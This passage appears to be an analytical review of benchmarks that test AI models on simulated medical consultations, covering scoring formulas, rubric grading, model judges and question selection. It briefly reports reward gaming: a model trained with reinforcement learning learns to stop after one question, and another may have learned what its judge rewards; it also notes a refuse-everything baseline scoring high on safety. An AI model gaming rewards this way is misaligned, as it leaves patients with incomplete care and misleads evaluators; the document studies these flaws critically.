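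The negation rule can also change the medical picture. In a sample conversation, the patient has had a lump in the hollow of the ear for over a year, and it has bled repeatedly for three months. The doctor model asks whether it has grown or hardened. Liao and colleagues classify this as a question that the file doesn't answer, yet the patient replies that there has been no change. Growth would make a bleeding lump more worrying, so this invented answer is reassuring. Similarly, if a case writer forgot to mention stools in a stomach case, the simulated patient would deny that they were black. The framework permits the safer answer, "I don't know", but its honesty measure checks for a denial.

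In AIE, the doctor model can also collect facts by giving advice. When it recommends an ear examination and a scan, the patient replies with the findings of an MRI scan he has already had. The model gets these findings immediately, whereas in real care a scan costs money and takes days.

Liu, Xue and colleagues removed most of the free text. In their MMD-Eval, two small models identify what the doctor is asking, look up the answer in a structured record and put it into a ready-made sentence. The simulated patient can't easily invent anything, but the models miss about 15% of the intentions behind the doctor's questions, and the record has no field for some good questions. In their example, the doctor model asks a woman with painful joints whether the pain is worst on waking or gets worse as she moves, which helps to tell inflammation from wear, and she answers that she is not sure.

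### MedConsultBench

*MedConsultBench*, published in January 2026 by the Chinese delivery and services company Meituan, takes both its cases and its rules from doctors' practice. It starts from 35,792 anonymised online consultations in 17 departments, averaging 13.1 messages each. It breaks each case into single facts, such as "fever for 3 days" or "no chest pain". For each diagnosis, it also lists at most 12 necessary facts, which doctors typically use to support the diagnosis or rule it out. Clinicians reviewed these lists.

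The developers then grouped the doctors' questions by similarity into 100 templates, such as time of onset, severity or medication history. During a test, the simulator matches the model's question to the nearest template and releases only the facts for that template. A question outside the 100 templates gets a stock evasive answer. This makes the patient consistent and prevents a model from getting all the facts with one broad question. However, a perceptive question may get only the stock answer if it is unusual.

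Each consultation has four stages. The model asks one question per turn for up to 20 turns, gives a ranked differential diagnosis, proposes a complete treatment plan, and deals with follow-up questions and new constraints, such as a medicine the patient can't afford. The developers tested 19 models from 2024 and 2025 on 12 main measures. The doctors' figures come from real consultations.

| Stage and measure | Doctors | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.1 (high) |
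|---|---|---|---|
| History: completeness | 1.785 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| History: redundant facts (lower is better) | 0.033 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| History: uncertainty removed per turn | 0.283 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| History: next question matches doctors' choice | 0.585 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| History: questions in the wrong order (lower is better) | 0.013 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Diagnosis: F1 for the main diagnoses | 0.735 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
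| Diagnosis: ranking | 0.951 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Treatment: plans without a serious safety error | 0.949 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Treatment: drug pairs with a severe interaction (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Treatment: medicines unsuitable for the patient (lower is better) | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Follow-up: appropriate replies | 0.840 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Follow-up: plans revised successfully | 0.814 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

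The completeness score combines thoroughness with speed:

completeness = (necessary facts found / all necessary facts) × (maximum turns / turns used)

A model that has found 9 of 12 facts when it makes its diagnosis at turn 10 of 20 scores 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Finding every fact in the first turn would score 20, not 1.0 as the explanation printed beside the formula says. A model scores 1.0 if it finds every fact and uses all 20 turns. The doctors scored 1.785, so 1.0 cannot be the maximum.

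The formula also rewards haste. A model that asks one question, learns one of the 12 facts and then makes its diagnosis scores 1/12 × 20, or 1.67, which is more than the careful model in the example. Gemini-3-Pro's 0.80 could mean that it found 80% of the facts in 20 turns or 40% in 10. Judging how thorough a model is requires separate figures for the share of facts found and the number of turns.

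The redundancy score has a similar flaw. It adds up the facts a model gathers beyond the necessary ones and weights them by importance, so a red flag counts three times as much as a minor symptom. If a red flag is missing from the list of necessary facts, a model that checks for it gets the largest penalty. Good doctors often check for dangerous conditions they consider unlikely, and this score discourages models from doing the same.

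The most useful result comes from scoring the same models in three ways. Gemini-3-Pro averages 0.76 under static scoring, 0.64 when the score takes the consultation process into account, and 0.52 under the full set of constraints. GPT-5.1 falls from 0.70 to 0.43, and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 0.55 to 0.21. The developers attribute the difference to "hidden errors", cases that look correct in a static test but rest on missing evidence or lead to an unsafe plan. For Gemini-3-Pro, the most common kind was omissions in questioning (9.1%), followed by unsafe treatment (5.9%) and failure to adapt the plan (5.8%).

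### Treatment plans and the model that refuses

Every model did worst at the last stage, where it has to revise its plan because, for example, the patient refuses injections or can't pay for a drug. Doctors face such requests every day. A revision succeeds if it respects the new constraint and keeps at least 90% of the original plan's quality, or 80% if no main diagnosis is involved. Gemini-3-Pro, the best model, succeeded in 49% of cases, against 81.4% for the doctors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 0.27 to 0.40 when its thinking mode, which lets it reason before answering, was switched on.

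For the safety score, a program checks each treatment plan against rules on contraindications (conditions in which a medicine should not be used), drug interactions and doses, and counts the plans that break no serious rule. To test whether the scores distinguish good consultations from bad ones, the developers ran GPT-5.1 and three deliberately useless systems on 50 cases. One of the three refused to give any medical advice, one asked every patient the same questions, and one gave random diagnoses and treatments.

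| System | Completeness | F1 for main diagnoses | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Fixed questions | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Random answers | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The system that refuses everything scores higher on safety than GPT-5.1, because a plan without medicines can't contain a dangerous one. It should therefore score 1.0, and the paper does not explain why it scores 0.95. More worryingly, 72% of the random plans pass despite having no connection to the patient's illness, because the rules catch dangerous medicines but not pointless ones. The safety score is meaningful only alongside the other two columns, where the refusing system scores zero.

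The benchmark's combined score is supposed to keep good questions from offsetting dangerous treatment. Its written rule caps the total at 0.45 for any model that makes one serious safety error. Every model in the published results scores below perfect on safety, yet 13 of the 19 have totals above 0.45, including Gemini-3-Pro at 0.81. The developers seem not to have applied the cap.

### Whether the baseline favours the doctors

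The doctors' measured lead in history taking is probably too large, because the developers derived the templates, the expected next questions and the correct order from doctors' consultations. One type of question has to come before another if doctors asked them in that order in at least 80% of the consultations that contained both, so doctors as a group are unlikely to break the rule often. *MedConsultBench* does not state whether the consultations behind the doctors' scores were separate from those behind the rules. If they overlap, the doctors were scored partly against rules derived from their own consultations.

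The doctors also talked to real patients, who volunteer facts and often answer more than one question at a time, while the models faced a simulator that releases only facts that match the question. The doctors' speed makes the difference larger. In a consultation of average length, the doctor writes perhaps six or seven messages, and at that pace would need just under 60% of the necessary facts for a completeness score of 1.785, so the doctors' score may reflect speed more than thoroughness.

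The doctors' advantage shrinks where their habits matter less, and on the main diagnoses Gemini-3-Pro does slightly better than they do. The gap in revising treatment plans is harder to dismiss, because that test measures whether the new plan works, and imitating doctors' questions doesn't help. The exact size of this gap is still uncertain, since real patients may have asked for easier changes than the scripted patients did.

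Recorded consultations can also make doctors look worse than they are. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations that include images, had physicians answer 200 cases with ample time and free access to reference works. It concluded from the results that ordinary online replies are a realistic baseline for human performance, but not its upper limit. A model that outperforms a busy doctor on a chat platform may therefore not outperform the same doctor given more time to think.

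### Grading a reply with a rubric

Simulated consultations are laborious to build, so much of the current testing instead uses rubrics to grade single replies. Most of these tests follow the design of HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same type, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the next reply. In one, a user asks which medicines for postpartum depression she can buy.

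Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, describe how the scoring works. Each criterion has a number of points, positive for something the reply should contain and negative for an error or a danger. It also belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. A model judge decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score for the conversation is:

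score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

The final result is the average over all conversations, and an average below zero counts as zero.

A judge can apply a criterion reliably only if the criterion is precise. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with patient records, includes instructions for writing criteria. Their example uses creatinine, a blood value that reflects kidney function. A good criterion reads "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL". A poor one requires only that the answer mention the value, so a reply with the wrong number could pass. For decisions that affect safety, the instructions also require a criterion that checks that the answer does not make a dangerous recommendation.

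An invented rubric for the first message from the man with stomach pain might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks which medicines he takes | +8 |
| Asks about black stools or vomiting blood | +7 |
| States which changes need emergency care | +5 |
| Recommends ibuprofen or a similar painkiller | −9 |

A reply that asks about black stools and explains when to go to an emergency department, but never asks about medicines, scores 12/20, or 0.6. If it also suggests ibuprofen for the pain, it scores (12 − 9)/20, or 0.15.

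Unlike entity F1, this method can reward reassurance, safety-netting and a well-chosen question, and distinguish "take ibuprofen" from "stop taking ibuprofen". But a rubric only covers what its writers thought of. As on MedBench, a model loses no points for recommending an unnecessary gastroscopy if no criterion mentions it. Unsupported recommendations are hard to list in advance because there are so many. A single-reply test also gives the model points for asking about medicines but doesn't check what it does with the answer.

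### HealthBench's successors and current scores

Models improved quickly on HealthBench. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 67.2 for the thinking version of GPT-5, released in August 2025. By November 2026 the benchmark had become much less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), which selects medical benchmarks and runs current models on them, used HealthBench to test eight models, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to much lighter ones. The standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points, and *InclusionMed* dropped the benchmark.

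The team kept HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark with 525 questions from clinicians. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case, and the scoring adjusts for length so that a model can't collect points by writing more. These are results for six of the ten models that rank highest in *InclusionMed*, with the median of all ten:

| Model | Assessment and diagnosis | Treatment planning | Patient communication | Safety and ethics |
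|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.4 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.8 | 55.5 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.8 | 39.1 | 61.4 | 21.0 |
| Median of ten models | 59.1 | 53.0 | 69.1 | 48.8 |

All ten models score higher on assessment than on treatment. They do best on patient communication, though that category has at most 32 tasks. Of the eight kinds of criterion in the rubrics, those about gathering and clarifying information have the lowest median pass rate, at 66.1%. OpenAI's models lead every column, but OpenAI built the benchmark and its GPT-5.4 is the judge. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose a judge from another company to avoid this kind of overlap.

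The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 when OpenAI launched the benchmark in April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians. About a third of the cases come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in models, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. This selection should lower the models' scores more than the doctors', so it doesn't explain the models' lead. Familiarity with rubrics might explain part of it, because OpenAI turns physicians' reviews of its models' replies into rubrics and uses them to improve the models, while a doctor answering a colleague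 has no reason to write for a checklist.

OpenAI has also had physicians, rather than a model, judge replies. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies by models and by other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than those written by physicians and found fewer missed red flags in them. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result suggests that the models' lead in written answers is not just an artifact of automatic grading.

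None of this measures a consultation with a patient. HealthBench Professional contains questions from clinicians, who already know which facts matter. *InclusionMed* searched 388 medical benchmarks and found none designed mainly for patients and the public, and only 79 that involve more than one round of interaction.

Rubrics also reflect assumptions from the place where they were written. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, with 1,022 criteria that physicians checked. A plain translation had left foreign emergency numbers, blood-pressure guidelines and medicines in place. In one case about cough syrup, replacing only the product's name would have led the rubric to penalize a correct statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. They graded 18 models with both the translated and the adapted version. The two versions ranked the models similarly, but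 similar rankings can hide many wrong verdicts on individual criteria. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge repeated the same grading.

### How far model judges agree with clinicians

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. In the Japanese study, two physicians independently judged the same replies and agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts (kappa 0.51). A model judge that agreed with a physician three quarters of the time would therefore do about as well as a second physician.

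HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, roughly meets that standard. OpenAI checked it on 60,896 examples and, according to the summary in *Health-SCORE* (2026), it matched or exceeded the average agreement among physicians in five of seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third. *MedRealMM* compared three judges from different companies with a panel of physicians on 1,797 criteria, and each judge agreed with the physicians about as well as the judges agreed with one another. In *MedConsultBench*, kappa between the judge and clinicians ranged from 0.69 for shared decision-making to 0.82 for medication safety, a little below the agreement between two clinicians.

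A lenient judge can look good when measured by overall agreement with physicians. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 items that physicians had already labelled. The physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answers "met" would agree with them 77% of the time and never catch a failure. Looking separately at the criteria that physicians had marked as not met showed which judges approved nearly everything. GPT-5, a stronger model, erred in the other direction, marking criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did.

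These judges all had written criteria and only had to decide whether a reply met them. Judges do much worse when they also have to work out what a good reply needs. In tests for *LiveMedBench* (2026), the scores of a judge without a rubric correlated at only 0.26 with physicians' scores. The judge favoured long answers and was not sensitive enough to safety hazards.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined omissions, which patients can't notice for themselves. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini, judged whether replies to patients were complete. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 is chance. Without the physicians' criteria, the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. They would have saved clinicians almost no work,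 because finding 90% of the incomplete replies would still have required reading at least 90% of all replies.

On HealthBench, the same judges scored 0.85 to 0.93 when given the physicians' criteria. DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result as circular, because their "clinician" labels for HealthBench came from GPT-4.1 applying those criteria. The result still shows that models apply a given checklist in much the same way. On their other dataset, MedExpert, where clinicians marked the omissions directly, no judge scored above 0.56. The judges were not the strongest models available, and newer ones may do better.

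Agreement among model judges does not show that they agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not with humans. Human preferences also need checking. When medical students and laypeople compared pairs of consultations in the AIE experiments, their preferences correlated most with the automatic measure of varied, fluent wording and least with the one for correct diagnosis.

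A judge and a clinician can reach the same verdict for different reasons. When both called a reply incomplete, they identified the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons overlapped partly in 45.2% and differed entirely in 30.2%. These percentages are estimates because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, compared the reasons. In one example, a pregnant woman asks about exercise with weights. The clinician's objection is that the reply doesn't tell her to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge's is that it doesn't explain when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. A developer who used the judge's comments to improve the reply would add several sensible warnings but still leave out the risk of falling weights.

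## Whether models ask the right questions

Language models often reach the right diagnosis when they receive the whole case, but they do worse when they start with only the patient's opening complaint and have to ask for the rest. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure this drop. Some also separate bad questions from bad conclusions, which need different remedies.

### What good questioning involves

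A fixed list of questions covers the basic facts, such as when the problem began and which medicines the patient takes, but it requires many turns and gives every fact equal weight. A good questioner also asks questions that help distinguish between the likely conditions, and checks for red flags even when a dangerous cause is unlikely.

A model needs to follow up on vague answers. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google project that trains a model on simulated consultations, describes a 33-year-old woman whose lips have swollen overnight. If the model asks about medicines, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill", and she gives its name, lisinopril, only if asked. She started taking it two weeks ago, and it can cause this kind of swelling, which may spread to the airway. A model that accepts her first answer has asked about medicines without learning which drug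 explains the swelling.

A good questioner also knows when to stop. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, set the stopping point where further information is unlikely to change the appropriate action. By this rule, a model should ask the man with the stomach pain about black stools before it stops, because a yes would change its advice from "see a doctor within a few days" to "go to an emergency department now". It can stop without knowing whether he has an ulcer or only an irritated stomach lining, because its advice is the same for both until he has had tests.

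### What a question is worth

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the man's pain is equally likely to come from an ulcer or from gallstones. The chatbot could ask whether eating eases the pain. Say 60% of patients with an ulcer would answer yes, but only 10% of patients with gallstones. A yes multiplies the odds of an ulcer by 60/10, from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. A no multiplies them by 40/90, which lowers the probability to 31%. If the chatbot instead asks whether he feels sick, and half the patients with each condition do, the odds stay at 1:1 whatever he answers.

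Information gain expresses this difference as a number. It uses entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a list of diagnoses with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on:

H = −(P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂ + …)

Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely diagnoses and 0 when one of them is certain. *MedKGI* (2025), which describes a system that chooses questions this way, defines the gain as the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it:

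gain = H(before) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

In the example, the man has a 35% chance of answering yes, which would leave 0.59 bits of uncertainty, and a 65% chance of answering no, which would leave 0.89 bits. The expected gain is about 0.21 bits, compared with none for the question about feeling sick.

This measure does not account for how dangerous a condition is. If there is a 2% chance that the man's stomach is bleeding, a question that settled whether it is would remove only 0.14 bits of uncertainty. That is less than the question about food would remove, although the bleeding could kill him. A program that chose its questions by information gain alone might never ask about bleeding.

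The calculation also relies on the model's own probabilities. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) warns that choosing tests by entropy can favour those that preserve a confident belief, even a wrong one, over those that challenge it. It recommends choosing the test that should change the probabilities most. Both rules would pick the same test if the model's probabilities before and after an answer were consistent, so the problem arises only because they are not.

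*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. Before each turn, the system lists possible diagnoses with probabilities, drafts questions that could confirm or refute them, and asks the one with the highest expected gain. It treats closely related diagnoses, such as two types of pneumonia, as nearly the same, so it doesn't waste questions telling them apart.

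In one case, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour, caused by an inflamed pancreas. Without the selection step, the model asked ten questions, almost all about the heart, lungs, blood vessels and chest wall, including two about the pulse in his arms. It diagnosed a heart problem. With the selection step, it also asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol, and it got the diagnosis right.

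In 469 cases where the model started with almost no information, choosing questions by information gain raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points over ordinary questioning. The 27-point gain that Wong and colleagues emphasise is measured against a model that asked no questions, so most of that gain came from asking questions at all.

### How many facts models find

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, measured how much questioning improves diagnosis over the patient's main complaint alone. Their benchmark, MAQuE, has 3,000 simulated patients from 21 medical departments. The model being tested asks questions for up to ten rounds. GPT-5 then makes every diagnosis from the transcript, so a model can't make up for poor questions by guessing the diagnosis well. To find the lower and upper limits, they also had GPT-5 diagnose from the main complaint alone and from the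 full record.

| What GPT-5 received | Correct diagnoses | Patient's facts found | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only | 40.4% | – | – |
| Consultation by DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5% | 22.6% | 5.1 |
| Consultation by Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 32.2% | 9.9 |
| Consultation by Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.2% | 38.5% | 9.7 |
| Consultation by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 28.8% | 6.7 |
| Consultation by GPT-4o | 69.2% | 37.4% | 9.6 |
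| Full record | 85.2% | – | – |

By asking questions, GPT-4o got almost two thirds of the way from the lower limit to the upper one with little more than a third of the facts, so a diagnosis does not need every fact. But no model came near the upper limit, even when Gong, Wang and colleagues let the consultations run for 20 rounds. Stopping early hurt DeepSeek-V3, which asked about five questions and scored almost ten points lower than Qwen3-8B, a model nearly 80 times smaller that used all its rounds.

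MAQuE's count of facts gives a decisive symptom the same weight as a trivial detail. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts only the questions that a competent doctor must ask in each case. Language models drafted these questions using medical guidelines, and a question stayed only if at least two of three experts voted to keep it. The benchmark, from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 5,200 invented cases and more than 60,000 criteria, or roughly a dozen per case. As in HealthBench, a model's score on a case is the share of the available points it earns.

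Gong, Fang and colleagues tested four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, levelling off at about 52% after nine or ten turns. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40%, and Qwen3-235B barely exceeded 30 to 35%. GPT-5 was below 30% at the fourth turn but was still improving at the end.

These figures may make the models look worse than they are. Consultations were limited to 12 turns, so a model that asks one question at a time would need almost every question to be on the list to score well. The paper also calls the same figure accuracy in one place and precision in another, so 52% is only a rough measure of how complete the questioning was. The differences between the models are more informative because all four had the same limit.

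### From exam cases to consultations

The largest drop appears in Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*. They took 1,387 diagnostic cases from medical exams and a medical journal and sorted the facts of each into a record with 24 fields. Fifteen models then diagnosed every case twice. Once they received the whole record, and once they received a short extract and could question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. All fifteen did worse in the consultation, by 13 to 39 percentage points. These are six of them:

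| Model | Correct with whole record | Correct after consultation | Available facts found | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 14.0% | 13.7 |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 10.2% | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 25.7% | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 30.0% | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 24.0% | 11.3 |

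Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions for longer than any other model and found twice as many facts as Kimi K2.5, but it was right far less often than Kimi. When Mohamed and colleagues varied the turn limit for each model, accuracy usually stopped rising after 6 to 12 turns, so later questions did little to improve accuracy even though they stayed on the subject. Questions became more relevant as the limit rose, and the model used as a judge rated at least 90% of most models' questions as relevant.

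Three resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and five models questioned the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The residents got 48% right on average after 7.3 turns, while the models averaged 27% after 12.3 turns. Stopping too early does not fully explain the models' lower accuracy. HuatuoGPT averaged 5.3 turns and got 25% right, while one resident averaged 5.6 turns and got 45% right. Unlike the model, the resident had usually asked something decisive before stopping. Rewarding a model for short consultations is therefore risky.

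Mohamed and colleagues also read 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could assign more than one type of failure to each. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with suspected heart failure gets breathless when lying flat. In 40%, the model hedged or suggested further tests although it already had enough evidence. In 13%, it gave a broad diagnosis when the facts supported a specific disease.

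So the most common failure came after the questioning. Some of these failures may not be failures outside an exam, because a chatbot that names two possible causes and the test that would distinguish them could serve a patient well. The exam cases also contain examination findings and test results that a real patient might not know, which probably explains part of the drop. The residents worked under the same restriction, so their lead over the models is better evidence of a weakness in the models than the drop is. But that comparison included only three doctors and 60 cases, and it did not include Kimi K2.5, the best model in the main test.

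### Separating the questions from the diagnosis

When a model both asks the questions and makes the diagnosis, a low score could come from poor questioning or poor diagnosis. *MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Baidu, measured how much this matters. Eight models questioned simulated patients in 170 Chinese cases, 100 from hospital records and 70 from online consultations. Each model then diagnosed the patients from its own transcripts, and DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed them from the same transcripts.

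Using a different model to diagnose from the same conversations changed the F1 for diagnoses by 2.2 to 19 points. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models, 5 reversed order on the hospital cases and 10 on the online cases. A ranking in which every model makes its own diagnoses can therefore rank a worse questioner above a better one.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' questions with those that medical annotators considered most important in each case. The score is again an F1, and each important question counts only once, so a model gets no extra credit for rephrasing a question it has already asked. On the hospital cases, GPT-5.4 scored highest for its questions, at 58.8, but DeepSeek-V3 scored only 36.3 when it made diagnoses from GPT-5.4's transcripts. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 46.2 for its questions, yet its transcripts led to a slightly better diagnosis score of 37.7.

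Within individual consultations the two scores were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.15 on the hospital cases and 0.10 on the online ones. Either the annotators' questions are often not the ones that decide the diagnosis, or DeepSeek-V3 fails to use the answers, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. But the weak correlations show that a model's coverage of expected questions, which *MedDialogRubrics* measures, is a poor substitute for checking whether the history it takes supports the right diagnosis.

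A fixed diagnosing model has its own biases, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other diagnosing models. The same model came first each time, but its lead shrank to 0.44 points when GPT-5.4 diagnosed the online cases.

### How the patient speaks

In a simulation, researchers can keep the medical facts the same and change only how the patient talks. Gong, Wang and colleagues made their simulated patient more difficult in steps, and used GPT-4o mini both to ask the questions and to make the diagnosis.

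| Patient's behaviour | Correct diagnoses | Facts found |
|---|---|---|
| Answers plainly | 57.6% | 51.3% |
| Also reveals at most three facts per answer | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| Also uses vague, everyday wording | 52.0% | 39.7% |
| Also forgets, misunderstands and gets upset | 51.4% | 39.5% |

Withholding facts greatly reduced how many the model found but hardly affected its diagnoses. Vague wording reduced the number of facts found by less but lowered diagnostic accuracy by more, perhaps because the model was given the relevant fact but did not recognise it. Clarifying an answer can therefore be more useful than moving on to the next topic.

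In MedRoundsQA, the patient's education affected accuracy most. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower with patients who spoke as if they had the least education than with those who spoke as if they had the most. Poor command of the language also lowered accuracy, while emotional state had little effect. In one pair of consultations, both patients have heart failure. The patient with more medical knowledge mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, and the model asks about breathlessness when lying flat. The other talks about eating too much salt, and the model's follow-up questions lead to a vague stomach complaint.

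The model in the second consultation could also have asked about swelling, but it followed the patient's explanation instead, as a chatbot might if the man with the stomach pain had blamed his lunch. The size of the effect with real patients is uncertain because a language model wrote the less educated patients' lines and may have exaggerated how such people talk.

### What prompting and training have improved

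Extra instructions have not reliably made models more accurate. Gong, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a list of subjects that doctors usually cover, and its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.6%. It also found fewer facts, because the list made its questions less flexible. Asking the model to reason step by step before each question lowered accuracy to 48.0%. When it chose the best of several drafted questions, accuracy was almost unchanged at 51.0%, but it generated six times as much text.

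All these versions already had instructions to interview the patient. Adding such an instruction to a model that has none makes a large difference, and seems to matter more than prescribing the questions. *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot. In one version the users led the conversation, and in the other four the model interviewed them. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average with the interviews. The chatbot counted as correct if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant had received from a health professional. The versions with set questions reached 77.5% and those in which the model chose its own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

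Training can change how a model asks questions, but a badly chosen reward makes its questioning worse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, on three simulated tasks in which every question carried a small penalty. When only the final decision earned a reward, the model often learned to stop after one question, because a quick, cautious decision was good enough in common cases and the rare emergencies hardly affected its average score.

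In one dangerous case of abdominal pain, the mathematically best strategy collected four findings before choosing emergency treatment. The model that had learned only from final decisions stopped after one. Another version, which also earned credit for questions that reduced uncertainty, collected four and chose correctly. A version that explored more widely collected eight, including some that didn't matter. The test set for this task had only two high-risk cases, so the example shows how this can happen but not how often. In the dosing task, too much credit for questions led the model to ask too many.

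Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with rewards for both the diagnosis and the coverage of important questions. On the hospital cases, its question score rose from 48.1 to 57.2, and the score for diagnoses based on the histories it took rose from 33.1 to 44.6. On the online cases, the question score rose by 7.9 points but the diagnosis score by only 2.0. The training cases came from hospital records, so part of what the model learned may be specific to that kind of case.

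In ResidencyRL, Liévin and colleagues trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated cases, rewarding it for thorough questioning, diagnosis, treatment and communication. They had to penalise long consultations because the model otherwise asked about every possible symptom. They then tested it on 200 cases with patients who, for example, hide facts or play down their symptoms. After training, it missed a critical question in 43.5% of consultations, down from 65.5%, and a red flag in 31.5%, down from 45.5%.

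The test used the same kind of model judge that had supplied the rewards, so the model may partly have learned what this judge scores highly. But physicians who did not know which model was which also preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of 97 other cases. The trained model still missed a critical question in more than two fifths of difficult consultations, which would be unacceptable in a doctor.

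### Whether the newest models have narrowed the gap

Newer models diagnose much better after a consultation than 2024 models did, but their questions have improved less. The best evidence comes from *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and records a diagnosis. The clinicians also listed topics the model must ask about, typically four per case.

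| Model | Required topics covered | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.5% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.8% | 29.4% |

Coverage of nearly 90% is much higher than in MAQuE, where no model found even 40% of the facts, mostly because the lists here are shorter. GPT-4o found 37.4% of the facts in MAQuE, which counts every detail, but covers 79.5% of the essential topics on these lists. From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, coverage rose by 8.5 points and the share of correct diagnoses by 21. GPT-5.4 diagnoses better than GPT-4o, although it covers fewer of the required topics.

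A model with 88% coverage can still leave many histories incomplete. If its omissions were independent of one another, it would miss at least one of four required topics in about 40% of cases. But some of these omissions may be harmless, because Fang and colleagues give no credit for a topic that the patient brings up unprompted. Even the best models pass fewer than 30% of cases outright, mainly because they fail to order all the required examinations.

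DeepSeek V4 Pro covers almost as many topics as GPT-6 Astra but is right in only 29.4% of cases. When Fang and colleagues gave it the patient's intake information in a single message, its accuracy was 34.5 percentage points higher. Its main problem is therefore what it does during or after a long exchange, not its choice of topics. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 percentage points more accurate in the consultation than with the single message, although part of this gain may come from the examinations it could order.

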